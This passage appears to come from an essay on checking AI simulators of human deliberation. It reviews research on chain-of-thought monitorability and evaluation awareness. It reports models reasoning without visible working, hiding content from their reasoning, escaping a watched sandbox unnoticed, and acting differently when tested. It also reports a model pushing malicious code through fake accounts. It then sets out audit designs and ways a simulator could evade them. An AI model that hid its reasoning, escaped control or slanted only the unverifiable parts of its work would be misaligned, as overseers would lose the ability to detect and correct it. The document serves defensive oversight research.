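Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators could keep this text in the record. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes the text only needs to let an overseer identify what matters, such as whether an action will cause harm. If the simulator wrote that the farmer would refuse but the group needs an agreement, that sentence would be enough to send sub-debate 18,204 to a panel.

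This source of evidence is getting weaker. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties overseers depend on were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), stated that some were weakening faster than expected.

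A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models leave content out without being told to. In another test, researchers told models to get out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards refused to try in 64% of all runs. When it did try, it got out unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

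The trend seems to come from improvements in the models themselves. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models do more without written reasoning when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes in architecture. Later reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction to doing more without written reasoning.

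This is a particular problem for a simulated reflection. A model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning can surely decide the same way whether a farmer gives in. Text prediction also makes a simulator good at imitating how people talk, so the most fluent simulators may reveal the least in their reasoning. Operators could require written reasoning throughout, but in Shao's replay of human puzzle discussions, the reasoning mode matched human behaviour less closely than the chat mode did.

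Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. Steering 40 generations towards a chosen verdict would probably take a simulator long reasoning, but making everybody a little too agreeable would take none, so monitoring is less likely to catch that departure.

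### Simulators that recognise a test

All these methods give misleading results if a simulator behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. A model can consider this without acting differently, so Anthropic also had investigators examine its internal states. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts these states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree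 about whether newer models behaved better in one evaluation because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

A trial before the reflection is weak evidence, because a simulator could imitate people carefully in the trial and less carefully afterwards. Sampling from a record that the operators have already committed to removes much of this problem, because the simulator can't have taken special care over sub-debates that the lottery chose later. The panels also examine the same transcripts that produced the verdict, so it doesn't matter whether the simulator believed it was being tested during the run.

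The checkers can protect the simulator's admissions in the same way. The simulator should state its probability for every finding as soon as each sub-debate ends, and the operators should store the answers in the record before they publish the root. If the operators asked only after the draw, the simulator might be able to tell from the questions which sub-debates the panels will hold.

The commitment can't hide which sub-debates humans are able to test. A simulator can easily tell an early generation's briefing, full of present-day concepts, from a later one about merged minds. It could therefore be accurate for ten generations and lean towards the handover for the next 30 without knowing anything about the lottery. Checkers can make this riskier for the simulator by including some late sub-debates that today's volunteers can judge by logic alone. They should scatter these among the rest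 and declare only their number in advance. But a capable simulator might recognise these too.
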